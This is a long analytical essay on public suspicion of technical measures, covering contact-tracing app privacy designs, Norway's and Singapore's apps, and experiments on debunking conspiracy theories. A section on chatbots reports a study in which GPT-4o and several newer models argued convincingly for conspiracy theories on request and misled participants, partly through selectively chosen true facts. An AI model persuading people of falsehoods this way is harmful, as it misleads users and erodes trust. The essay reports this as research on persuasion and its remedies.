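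On 6 July 2025, a 39-year-old man climbed the fence around television station KWTV's weather radar in Oklahoma City. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Man charged with vandalizing weather radar at Oklahoma TV station* (2025), he disabled the power supply, smashed the meter and destroyed the controls of the backup generator. The station, which uses the radar to track severe storms and warn viewers, soon restored service. The man pleaded guilty, and in February 2026 a court gave him a ten-year suspended sentence and ordered a mental health evaluation.

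The accused man's motive is less certain than the headlines implied. When a KWTV reporter asked the founder of Veterans on Patrol whether the group was responsible, he replied, "We're responsible for a lot more than that." *‘Veterans on Patrol’ member charged with vandalizing OKC TV station weather radar*, in the Southwest Ledger, treated the connection as established. But *Oklahoma man accused of targeting television news weather radar* (2025) reports that police said they could not confirm one, and a group that wants attention has reason to claim an attack it had no part in. Prosecutors also accused the man of cutting a neighbour's internet cable two days later, which has no obvious connection with the weather. The founder's public calls for attacks on weather radars, which track tornadoes across the country, are better documented.

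## Contact-tracing apps, designed with surveillance fears in mind

In April 2020, while arsonists were burning masts in Britain, several governments were preparing to ask people to install an app that would record who they had been near. The apps were meant for contact tracing, in which health workers normally interview a patient to find people the patient may have infected, then ask those people to stay at home. Interviews were too slow for COVID-19, because about half of all transmission happened before the infected person had symptoms, according to *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer et al., 2020). They also miss strangers, since few people can name the passenger who sat next to them on a bus.

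Phones can fill that gap with Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects them to headphones. Each phone broadcasts a code, and nearby phones store it with the signal's strength, which gives a rough idea of the distance. But police or employers would also be interested in a list of who met whom. Troncoso and colleagues at European universities wrote that a common worry about such systems was function creep, the use of data for purposes beyond the original one. They predicted that only apps designed for privacy were likely to be widely accepted.

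### Where the matching happens

In both main designs, phones change their codes every few minutes so that a shop with a Bluetooth receiver cannot recognise a returning customer. The designs differ in who can link the codes to people.

In a centralized design, the health authority creates the codes and sends them to the phones. When a user tests positive, her phone uploads the codes it has received from nearby phones, and the server looks up whose they are and warns those people. *SpreadMeNot* (2020), which proposes a rival system, points out that under one such design, the European PEPP-PT, anyone who holds the authority's keys can track every registered user. But epidemiologists also get a map of contacts that could help them understand how the disease spreads.

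In DP-3T, the decentralised design by Troncoso and colleagues, phones create the codes themselves. Each phone starts with a random secret number, called a seed. Every day it computes a new seed from the previous one, SK<sub>t</sub> = H(SK<sub>t−1</sub>), where H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It then derives that day's codes from the seed. If each code lasts 15 minutes, the phone needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 codes a day, which it broadcasts in random order. It keeps its own seeds, and the codes it receives from nearby phones, for 14 days.

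Once the health authority authorises it, an infected user sends the server the seed for the first day she was contagious. All other phones download that seed, recompute her codes from that day on, and check them against the codes they have stored. Her phone then picks a new random seed, so nobody can use the published one to follow her afterwards. Apple and Google announced a very similar system for their phones on 10 April 2020. The main difference is that in their system the phone picks an unrelated seed every day.

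Suppose two strangers, Sara and Ben, sit side by side on a bus for 20 minutes on Tuesday. Each phone stores two or three of the other's codes. On Thursday Sara starts to cough, and on Friday she tests positive. The authority counts her as contagious from Tuesday, two days before her symptoms. Under DP-3T, her phone uploads Tuesday's seed and the date, 34 bytes in all. Ben's phone downloads them, uses the seed to generate Sara's 96 codes for Tuesday, finds the ones it stored on the bus and shows Ben a warning.

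| Who | Central design | DP-3T |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Sara's phone was near Ben's on Tuesday | An infected person's codes, but nothing about Ben |
| Ben | He was near someone infected | The same |
| Sara | Nothing about Ben | Nothing about Ben |
| A passenger secretly logging Bluetooth codes | Nothing | Which of the logged codes came from one infected person |

The server in DP-3T cannot give the police a list of a user's contacts, even under a court order, because it never has one. Police who seized two users' phones could in principle still work out whether the phones had been near each other, since each phone stores its own seeds and the codes it has received.

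The last row of the table shows a weakness. If the passenger also noted who was sitting where, he could work out that Sara was infected. The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay argued that decentralisation creates new ways to attack privacy, and *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) likewise describes DP-3T as protecting Ben better than it protects Sara. Troncoso and colleagues offered a second version that publishes scrambled codes instead of seeds and lets Sara leave out any hours she chooses, but phones have to download more data. The choice between the two main designs therefore depends on whether a person is more afraid of the state or of inquisitive neighbours, and people can reasonably differ on that.

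### Germany and Britain reach the same design

In Germany, the public argument over privacy began with the choice between a central and a decentralised system, according to *Why Individuals Do (Not) Use Contact Tracing Apps*. The government had leaned towards a central system but changed its mind in late April 2020. On 16 June, it launched the Corona-Warn-App, a voluntary app built on Apple and Google's system. The developers published the entire source code, according to *The Trade-Off Between Security and Freedom*, so outside programmers could check the privacy claims.

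*Utilizing Health Behavior Change and Technology Acceptance Models* reports that people had downloaded the app 27.5 million times by 7 May 2021, equal to 33.1 percent of the population. Some of those were probably repeat downloads on new phones, so fewer people used it. The survey in *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* had predicted that 34.7 percent of people aged 18 to 77 would adopt it. The largest barrier was unwillingness to install the app and use it correctly, ahead of not owning a suitable phone.

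Britain adopted the same design mostly for technical reasons. The health service's technology unit, NHSX, began work on a central app in March 2020 and started a trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May. In a memo to ministers on 15 June, *NHS COVID 19 App* (2020), NHSX's chief executive, Matthew Gould, and Mark Bailie of the tracing programme said the app was failing. They reported that in the latest field trial it detected 69 percent of encounters on Android phones but only 4 percent on iPhones, which sent out their codes without picking up anyone else's. A test version built on Apple and Google's system detected 99 percent on both but was worse at judging distance, and Gould and Bailie considered neither app ready.

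Buchan (2020), in *Coronavirus*, reported that the government announced the switch on 18 June. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, complained that his app would not work because Apple refused to change its system. Apple and Google gave health authorities access to their own system only if the app was decentralised and did not use location data. Those terms protected British users, but they came from two American companies that voters could not remove.

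The app finally came out in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, and more than 10 million phones had it within days. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, counted 13.5 million active users that December, or 29 percent of people over 16. The number rose to 18 million, or 38 percent, in early July 2021, after the government began requiring visitors to leave their details at some venues, which the app made easy. Then so many people received orders to isolate that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic", and by late September the number fell to 14.6 million. The privacy design stayed the same, so it cannot explain the rise or the fall.

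Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Their estimates for cases range from 450,000 to 1.4 million, mainly because they had to assume how well people obeyed the warnings. The results call for some caution because the team included staff of the company that built the app and of the agency responsible for it. Even the low estimate contradicts a frequent claim by critics of the German app that such an app is useless unless more than half the population installs it. The claim came from a model in which 56 percent of people had to use the app to contain the epidemic, but an app can fall well short of that and still prevent infections.

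Many people could not take part. Digitally excluded people had trouble using the apps, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the public inquiry's November 2026 report on testing and tracing.

### Norway's two apps

Norway launched Smittestopp ("infection stop") on 16 April 2020, and it collected far more data than either British version. Datatilsynet's *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (2020), a formal notice from the national data regulator, records that the app collected each user's phone number, age, continuous GPS position and Bluetooth contacts. The app sent all this to a central store about once an hour, whether or not the user was ill, and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (NIPH) could keep it for 30 days. The NIPH wanted the data both to warn people and to study how the population moved, and users could not agree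 to one use without the other. Only residents of three test municipalities could receive warnings, but the app collected data from users nationwide.

The government had authorised the app by regulation without consulting the public. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021) notes that three weeks passed between the regulation and the launch, which was enough time for at least a short consultation. Amnesty International then criticised the near-live tracking of users' locations, and parliament demanded that the institute separate the two purposes.

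On 12 June the regulator announced that it intended to ban the processing of the app's data. It argued mainly that such a deep intrusion was no longer proportionate, because infections were few, about 14 percent of people over 16 used the app, and the institute had not shown that it worked. The institute suspended the app on 15 June and began deleting the data. Its director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, objected in an NIPH statement that Norway would be less prepared and have poorer control of transmission. The formal ban followed in July. *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), a statement by the regulator that the European Data Protection Board republished, shows that the regulator had not ruled out a better app.

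That app, built on Apple and Google's system, came out on 21 December 2020, after the institute had invited outside experts and activists to advise on it. Norwegians downloaded this private app just over 1 million times in ten months, whereas they had downloaded the intrusive first one 1.5 million times within a few months. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* calls the second app "harmless, but probably useless". The comparison is unfair, because the first app came out in the frightening early weeks of the pandemic and the second followed a public failure. Downloads also overstate use of the first app, which had only about 600,000 active users by early June, according to Healthcare IT News' *Norway contact tracing app temporarily banned*.

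### What the Singapore police could ask for

Singapore released its app, TraceTogether, on 20 March 2020 and later added a small token for people without smartphones. The app recorded Bluetooth contacts but no locations, and it kept them encrypted on the device for 25 days unless the user fell ill and agreed to upload them. The government issued the codes that devices exchanged, so it could tell whose they were. It had promised in the privacy policy that the data would "only be used solely for the purpose of contact tracing", according to MIT Technology Review's *Singapore's police now have access to contact tracing data* (2021). Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, gave the same assurance in June 2020.

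On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day, Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, told parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

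According to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, a member of the public asked Balakrishnan in late October whether he was sure the data would not be used in murder cases. His staff then told him that the code applied and that the police had already requested data once. Balakrishnan said he would have corrected the record anyway after an internal review, but for about two months people kept joining, relying on an assurance he knew to be false.

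Someone who warned in mid-2020 that the police would get the data might have sounded like a conspiracy theorist but would have been right. The fear of function creep was justified, as it was with the Sacramento utility's tips to police. The minister's account, if true, describes an oversight followed by a long silence. It does not support the further claim that the government built the app to help detectives.

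The government admitted its error on 8 January, and parliament debated a law on 2 February. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), an announcement on the information ministry's website, explains that police may use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misuse it face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both, and agencies must delete the data after the pandemic. The law gave users more protection than they actually had in 2020 but less than ministers had promised. In a speech, the opposition Workers' Party (2021) argued that the government could have avoided the furore by being clear about the police's powers from the beginning.

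Balakrishnan told parliament that 350 people had asked for their data to be deleted in the past month, while 390,000 had joined. Participation rose from 78 percent of residents to more than 80 percent. These figures are weak evidence of continued trust because, according to MIT Technology Review, the government had just made participation compulsory. The 350 would also exclude residents who were angry about the police but kept the app and switched off its Bluetooth.

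### Whether a private design persuaded people

| App | Design | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Central | 78% of residents had the app or token, January 2021 |
| England and Wales | Decentralised | 29% of people over 16, December 2020 |
| Germany | Decentralised | Downloads equal to 33% of the population, May 2021 |
| Norway, first app | Central, with GPS | 14% of people over 16, June 2020 |

This table cannot show that people prefer a central design, because the countries measured use differently, Singapore required participation, and the epidemic was far worse in Britain that December than in Norway in June. The German figure also does not prove that privacy created trust. To measure the effect of the design itself, researchers have to describe different apps to similar people and compare their answers.

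Several studies of which app designs people would install have produced conflicting results. *Apps Against the Spread* (2020) describes an American experiment in which only two features had a statistically significant effect on how likely people said they were to download an app. They preferred decentralised storage, and Bluetooth to location tracking. But in *Decentralized is not risk-free* (2020), 208 Americans rated six designs and were significantly more willing to install a centralised app. They also liked apps that showed them where infected people had been, which DP-3T was designed not to do. Perhaps some of them worried more about exposing information to their neighbours than to the state.

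British participants in *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* also preferred a central system, run by the National Health Service. The researchers first had some of them read a text about data breaches becoming more common, but it did not significantly change their choices. The team suggests that trust in the health service outweighed the worry about breaches. However, the central option also worked with human contact tracers, so participants may have chosen it because it seemed more useful.

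The largest of these experiments, in *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App* (2020), involved 1,963 Americans. The researchers varied the storage design, the use of location, the organisation behind the app and the description of its security risks. Differences between people, such as how much they feared the virus or cared about helping others, mattered more than any of these choices. All of these studies measured intentions, which predict behaviour poorly. In *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, researchers described an app to people in five countries without mentioning where it would store the data, and about three quarters said they would install it. That is more than twice the share implied by German downloads.

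People who refused the apps often gave reasons that a better protocol could not address. In a May 2020 survey in Wales, reported in *To Use or Not to Use a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, mistrust of the government was the most common reason, ahead of data security, privacy and doubts about whether the app would work. *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing* found that people in France who trusted politicians were more likely to intend to use the app. It also mentions that the prime minister and two other ministers had not downloaded it. Trust in government existed before the apps, so a country where that trust was high might have had high use with either design.

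Many people also never learned what the design guaranteed. *Public attitudes towards COVID‐19 contact tracing apps* describes British focus groups in which some participants thought the app would show other users a map of infected people. People who believe this cannot be reassured by a hash function, only by someone they already trust who understands the design. Germany may have helped by publishing its app's code, which independent programmers could then check. *Apps Against the Spread* summarises a German study of 518 people, which found that those most critical of tracing apps cared about strong privacy and benefits to themselves, while the undecided cared more about convenience.

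Privacy engineering has even less to offer people who think the pandemic itself is a plot. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* surveyed 4,357 Germans in four rounds. The third included a question on whether "selfish interests have conspired" to present COVID-19 as a major threat. Anyone who believes this has no reason to install a tracing app, wherever it stores the data. Across the surveys, the paper found that confidence in the app's security and belief in its effectiveness played a key role in adoption. Both findings are correlations, and people may have come to think better of the app after installing it.

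Because the German and British apps were decentralised, their governments, unlike Singapore's, had no central list of contacts that police could obtain under a forgotten law. That was a good reason to accept the apps, though there is little sign that it was why most users did. The design also made the apps harder to assess. Gould and Bailie warned in June 2020 that apps which share no user data would be difficult to evaluate, and Kendall and colleagues later had to work from anonymous totals. Having less data about users makes it harder for a health authority to prove to doubters that its app works.

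## Experiments on debunking, openness and fair procedure

Officials in the four cases ridiculed, reassured or overruled people who suspected a plot, and sometimes gave way to them. These responses were not assigned at random, so the cases cannot show what made the difference. Experiments can provide better evidence, but they measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people believe a conspiracy theory, whether they trust the institution behind a measure, and whether they accept the measure. A voter in La Crosse could have stopped believing in the communist plot and still voted against fluoridation because she wanted to decide for herself what to swallow. Singapore's residents could keep a compulsory tracing app without trusting the government.

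Psychologists usually report the effect of an intervention in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Suppose belief in a conspiracy theory averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. An effect of 0.2, which psychologists call small, would lower the average to 56. A medium effect of 0.5 would lower it to 50, and a large effect of 0.8 would lower it to 44.

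### Arguing before and after people hear the theory

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023), the first broad review of such experiments, found only 25 studies, with 7,179 participants, in the literature up to June 2021. Of the 48 comparisons taken from these studies, 21 showed a change in belief, usually a small one. Ordinary debunking, done after people have heard a theory, had little effect. Effect sizes were 0.13 to 0.29 for factual counterarguments and 0.11 to 0.20 for ridiculing believers. Appeals to empathy with the people whom conspiracy theories harm had almost no effect. Calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" instead of an "idea" made no difference to whether people believed it.

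Prebunking looked much better. Researchers give people a weakened form of the conspiracy argument together with its refutation before they meet the full version, an approach modelled on vaccination. A single article that tried this produced two of the three largest effects in the review, 1.31 for a prebunk that corrected the facts and 0.91 for one that exposed the faulty logic. But when the experimenters first warned people that someone was about to try to influence them, much of the benefit was lost. O'Mahony and colleagues write that all five prebunks worked, although their table lists one after which belief was slightly higher than in the comparison group. Almost all the studies measured belief only for a short time. The exception was a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience, which had an effect of 1.07, but few residents will take a course like that before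 an electricity meter is installed.

A public agency is fairly well placed to prebunk, because it knows what it is about to build and can often guess the rumours. Prebunking requires naming a rumour and refuting it, so publishing measurements, as Ofcom did for 5G, does not count. But naming a rumour can spread it, as Gateshead council's denial about streetlights did.

Later evidence has lowered expectations. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Lukasz Stasielowicz of the University of Salzburg pooled 273 results from 56 samples totalling 27,996 people. The average effect was 0.16, or about 3 points on the scale above, and some interventions strengthened belief. Interventions that checked specific claims and tailored their content to the belief could exceed 0.3, which is still well below the prebunking results that O'Mahony and colleagues had reported from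 a handful of studies. Stasielowicz rated 82 percent of the studies as at high risk of bias. One reason, according to Dolan (2026) in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, is that people who read arguments against a conspiracy theory can guess what the researchers hope to find.

O'Mahony and colleagues also recommended tasks that prompt analytical thinking, such as reading text in a hard-to-read font. Their evidence for these tasks all came from one paper reporting four studies, and *Fighting fire with fire*, a newer article on prebunking, describes the effects of such prompts as limited or dependent on context.

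### Chatbots that answer a person's own reasons

People can believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons, and a leaflet can address only some of those reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that this was why debunking usually failed. They asked 2,190 Americans to each describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the person's reasons and rating and instructed it to argue against the theory. The conversation lasted three rounds and about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Afterwards, both groups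 rated their sentences again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people who argued with the model lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first study, 27 percent of them ended up on the "false" side of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the controls. The researchers questioned participants in the first study again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old belief, the difference would still be 12.7 points.

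A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1 percent of participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, and the conversations did not significantly reduce their belief in it. This group was too small for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the model did not reduce belief in every conspiracy theory, true or false.

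For a utility or a regulator, the limits of this effect matter as much as its average size. Belief fell by only about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. It also fell less among people with less trust in institutions, who are the most likely to suspect a water board. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, though few people had such intentions at the start. The participants were paid survey-takers, and Costello and his co-authors think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

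Costello, Pennycook and Rand later tested what made the method work in two experiments with 2,193 Americans (*Just the Facts*, 2026). In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
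| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In the second experiment, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8, compared with 1.4 in the control group. A utility could therefore get much of the benefit by answering a resident's letter point by point. Costello and colleagues think that people might do as well as the AI if they had the same evidence at hand.

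Telling participants about the AI's aim made little difference, whereas a similar warning had undone much of the benefit in the older prebunking research. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so disclosure may have made the conversations moderately less effective without the experiment detecting it. The researchers also measured belief immediately after the conversation, so the evidence that the effect lasts still comes from the 2024 trial.

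Public bodies often have to answer a rumour before much evidence exists. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether conversations with a large language model could help in such cases. They ran experiments within eleven days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). In both, the conversation lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points more than small talk did. It also lowered belief more than a static list of the known facts, by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second. People can become less sure of a plot without trusting the official account much more. Trust in that account did not rise significantly after the Trump shooting, when there was hardly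 an official account to trust. It rose by 5 points in the Kirk study, but not significantly more than among people who had only read the list.

It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to later events. Two months after the first experiment, people who had argued with the AI were less likely to suspect a hidden truth behind a second attempt on Trump's life. The follow-up to the Kirk study found no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, though participants' general belief in conspiracies was 3 points lower.

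More troublingly, the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for it or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories almost as well. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it, and their trust in AI rose more after the AI had misled them.

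The researchers found two remedies. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to below its starting point. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, its case for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its case against them still lowered belief by about 11. Of four newer models tested, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. A change of mind after a conversation is therefore poor evidence that the argument was sound.

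Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in all of these newer studies, so none of them is an independent check on the original. Stasielowicz, whose pooled average was far lower than the effects in the chatbot trials, told Dolan that only a few experiments had examined chatbots and that the field needed more long-term ones. The trials measured beliefs, trust and intentions, but did not test whether someone who gives up a theory about 5G will accept a mast near their home.

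### Openness lowers acceptance and protects trust

Experiments on vaccines address that question more directly because they measure both acceptance and trust. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, compared descriptions of a vaccine in preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Some descriptions were open about neutral or favourable facts, some were open about drawbacks such as side effects, and others were vague and reassuring.

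Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that openness increased support for the vaccine when the facts were neutral or good. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance also lowered acceptance, but it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the work, explains that vagueness makes people uncertain and makes them feel that someone may be misleading them.

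Openness creates a dilemma for an agency only when it has bad news to disclose, such as a rare but serious side effect of a vaccine. In an invented example, a million people are waiting for a vaccine, and disclosing its risks lowers uptake from 80 to 75 percent. Fifty thousand more people then go into the winter unprotected, and some of them may die. The extra trust helps later, perhaps in the next epidemic and perhaps for different people, and nobody can count the lives it will save. Being vague doesn't solve this, because in these experiments vagueness reduced both acceptance and trust. But an official who cares only about this month's uptake still has a reason to omit the side effect and talk about the benefits.

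Lower acceptance after open communication is not always a bad outcome. Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based", and a doctor can discuss a known risk with a worried patient. Some people may be right to refuse, if people like them face a higher risk or benefit less. Hesitancy that follows vague communication is harder to address, because it concerns what the authorities might be hiding.

Other studies broadly support openness, though less dramatically. In a randomised trial in April 2021, British adults read either a balanced account of the evidence on COVID-19 vaccines or a persuasive message. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers overall found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results, which suggests that the pattern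 extends beyond medicine. The gain in trust was small, however, and does not show that any sceptics changed their minds about nuclear power.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey in which almost 35 percent of 763 people who were hesitant about the vaccine said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of that group found the statements incomprehensible, and 61 percent said that important information was missing. People are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusted vaccines may blame the statements afterwards, but the complaints are still useful for deciding what to fix.

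Openness about doubt can also reduce trust. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in *Science*, tested a revised statement on vaccines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that stressed uncertainty. People who read it thought vaccines riskier, trusted the CDC less and reasoned in more conspiratorial ways, whatever their politics, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. This seems to contradict Petersen's result, because here bad news lowered trust. The most likely explanation is that disclosing a documented side effect differs from expressing more doubt than the evidence supports. But readers of a single web page can't easily tell these apart, so this may not fully reconcile the two results. In an announcement published by LISAvienna, Vienna's life-science platform, the researchers advise keeping such statements in line with the evidence,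 documenting any changes, and testing the wording on the public first.

### A fair hearing

Openness alone does not give the public a say in decisions. The Dutch psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen argues in *Empowerment as a tool to reduce belief in conspiracy theories* that people who feel powerful and in control of their surroundings are less drawn to conspiracy theories. He recommends that authorities follow the principles of procedural justice, which means making decisions in a way that people can recognise as fair. One of these principles is "voice", a chance to state one's case before the decision.

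Part of the argument rests on weak evidence. In the studies that O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed, exercises that made people feel more in control had effects ranging from a slight increase in conspiracy belief (0.13) to a nearly medium decrease (0.49). That fits Stojanov and Halberstadt's finding that personal control matters little. But such exercises don't resemble a public hearing much, because remembering a time when one felt in control doesn't change who makes decisions about the water supply.

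Conspiracy beliefs may also affect how fair people think a procedure is. In *Conspiracy beliefs predict perceptions of procedural justice*, Frenzel, Pummerer and colleagues asked 4,939 people up to five times between May 2022 and September 2023 how fairly the government had made its COVID-19 policies. Belief in political conspiracies about the pandemic predicted how fair people thought the procedures were. Someone who thinks the council is in the pay of the phone companies will probably see a public meeting as a sham, however well the council runs it. A fair procedure may therefore help most before people have made up their minds or become suspicious.

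Neither work shows that a hearing changed opinions about actual infrastructure. Van Prooijen's chapter makes a recommendation, and Frenzel and colleagues observed people's views of policies already in force. In a direct test, a utility about to install meters in many towns would hold proper hearings in a randomly chosen half of them, and researchers would compare refusals and complaints a year later. Such a trial would cost little compared with PG&E's $2.2 billion programme. Until someone runs one, the case for hearings rests partly on episodes such as Stevens Point and Fairfax, where officials or a utility bypassed residents and opposition grew, and partly on the argument that people are entitled to a say in what enters their homes.

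### When persuasion becomes manipulation

An authority may be manipulating people if it talks them out of their suspicions without changing the measure itself. Suppose that in mid-2020 Singapore had offered a chatbot to answer worries about TraceTogether, using the privacy policy and the minister's public assurance. Users who feared that the police could get their data would have been wrongly reassured, even if nobody involved had meant to deceive them. A prebunk against the "rumour" of police access would have misled people in the same way, but earlier.

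Persuasion can also remove the pressure to improve a measure. If a campaign had convinced the Dutch public that quarter-hourly meter readings were nothing to worry about, the Senate would have had less reason to block compulsory smart meters.

Giving people reasons is arguably different from manipulating them. Manipulation usually depends on concealment, whereas most of the chatbots' effect depended on facts and arguments, and it largely survived when participants knew what the AI was trying to do. Some suspicions also arise without any fault in the measure. 5G masts never spread a virus, so engineers had no such fault to fix. Van Prooijen (2023) contrasts such cases with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A government can investigate a real injustice, compensate the victims and change its procedures, but it has a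 harder task when citizens resent something that never happened. Leaving false beliefs unchallenged also harms people, such as the technicians who were harassed in 2020. *Belief in conspiracy theories*, a survey of the research, defends efforts to reduce beliefs that are unlikely to be true, but adds that citizens need not "uncritically accept any policy proposal of power holders".

The reply works for claims like the one about the virus, provided that the persuader does more than avoid false statements. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate statements, belief in them still rose, because a selection of true facts can create a false impression. A utility could mislead people in the same way by citing the accuracy tests on its meters and leaving out the police requests for data. Honest persuasion has to include the facts that count against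 the measure, and Petersen's experiments suggest that this will reduce acceptance somewhat. It is also safer if someone other than the utility runs the chatbot and publishes its instructions, since users are poor at noticing when an AI misleads them.

Information is the wrong remedy when a complaint is sound. Teaching Fairfax's residents about radio waves would not have changed the fact that PG&E installed its equipment without applying for the town's permit.

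## What the older cases share, and why similar measures met little resistance

Each of the four older cases included at least one sound complaint alongside the false ones, and they have other features in common.

| | Fluoridation | Smart meters (California) | 5G masts (Britain) | Tracing apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people refuse? | Only by buying other water | From 2012, for a fee | No | Yes, though Singapore later required participation |
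| Could they perceive the exposure? | No | No | They saw the mast but not its signal | No, but most had installed the app themselves |
| Who decided? | Councils, health boards, sometimes voters | State regulator and utilities | Phone companies and national government | National governments, often on Apple and Google's terms |
| Who profited? | Firms selling an industrial by-product | Utilities, which saved on meter readers | Phone companies and equipment makers | Firms hired to build the apps |
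| Documented misconduct | Stevens Point's secret order | A PG&E manager posed as an activist | None comparable | A Singapore minister left a false assurance uncorrected |
| New uses of data | No data collected | Sacramento's utility searched records for police | No personal data at issue | Singapore's police requested data |
| Who organised the opposition? | Local campaigners, right-wing groups | Health campaigners, towns, the Tea Party | Online groups | Privacy researchers, Amnesty |
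| What followed each response | Ridicule ended the communist story but not the objections; a vote in Calgary restored fluoridation | Accuracy tests appeared as protest moved to health; few people paid to opt out | Published readings did not prevent the fires; the rumour later faded | Norway withdrew its app, and fewer people downloaded the private successor; Singapore passed legal limits |

In all four cases people could not perceive the exposure itself, and the residents affected seldom made the decision. These features may make opposition more likely, but a list made up only of controversies can't show that they do, because measures that nobody protested about may share them. Suppose a country adopts 200 technical measures, 160 of them imperceptible, and ten lead to disputes. If eight of those ten are imperceptible, that is the same share as among all 200, so the disputes are no evidence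 that imperceptibility makes opposition more likely. Research on fluoridation had this gap. Martin cites a 1971 review in which Motz pointed out that nobody had surveyed towns where fluoridation never became controversial.

Chlorinated water and iodised salt provide part of the missing comparison. Both spread widely and met less lasting resistance than fluoridation, though both faced some opposition. Because these cases are also hand-picked, they can show that a supposed cause is not enough to produce a lasting dispute, but not how often it does.

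### Chlorine in the water

Chlorine kills the bacteria that spread typhoid through a water supply. *Chlorination of Water* (Race, 1918) credits A. C. Houston with its first systematic use, in Lincoln, England, during a severe typhoid epidemic in 1904–05. Dr John Leal brought the method to Jersey City in 1908 despite heavy opposition from his peers, according to *History of Chlorination* (2018) by ASDWA, an association of American state water officials. *How one man poisoned a city's water supply*, an article reposted on a web forum, adds that Leal told neither the public nor the authorities. In a lawsuit over whether the process purified the water adequately, the court found that it removed the dangerous germs and left "no deleterious substances" behind. By 1918 more than 1,000 North American cities and towns were using chlorination.

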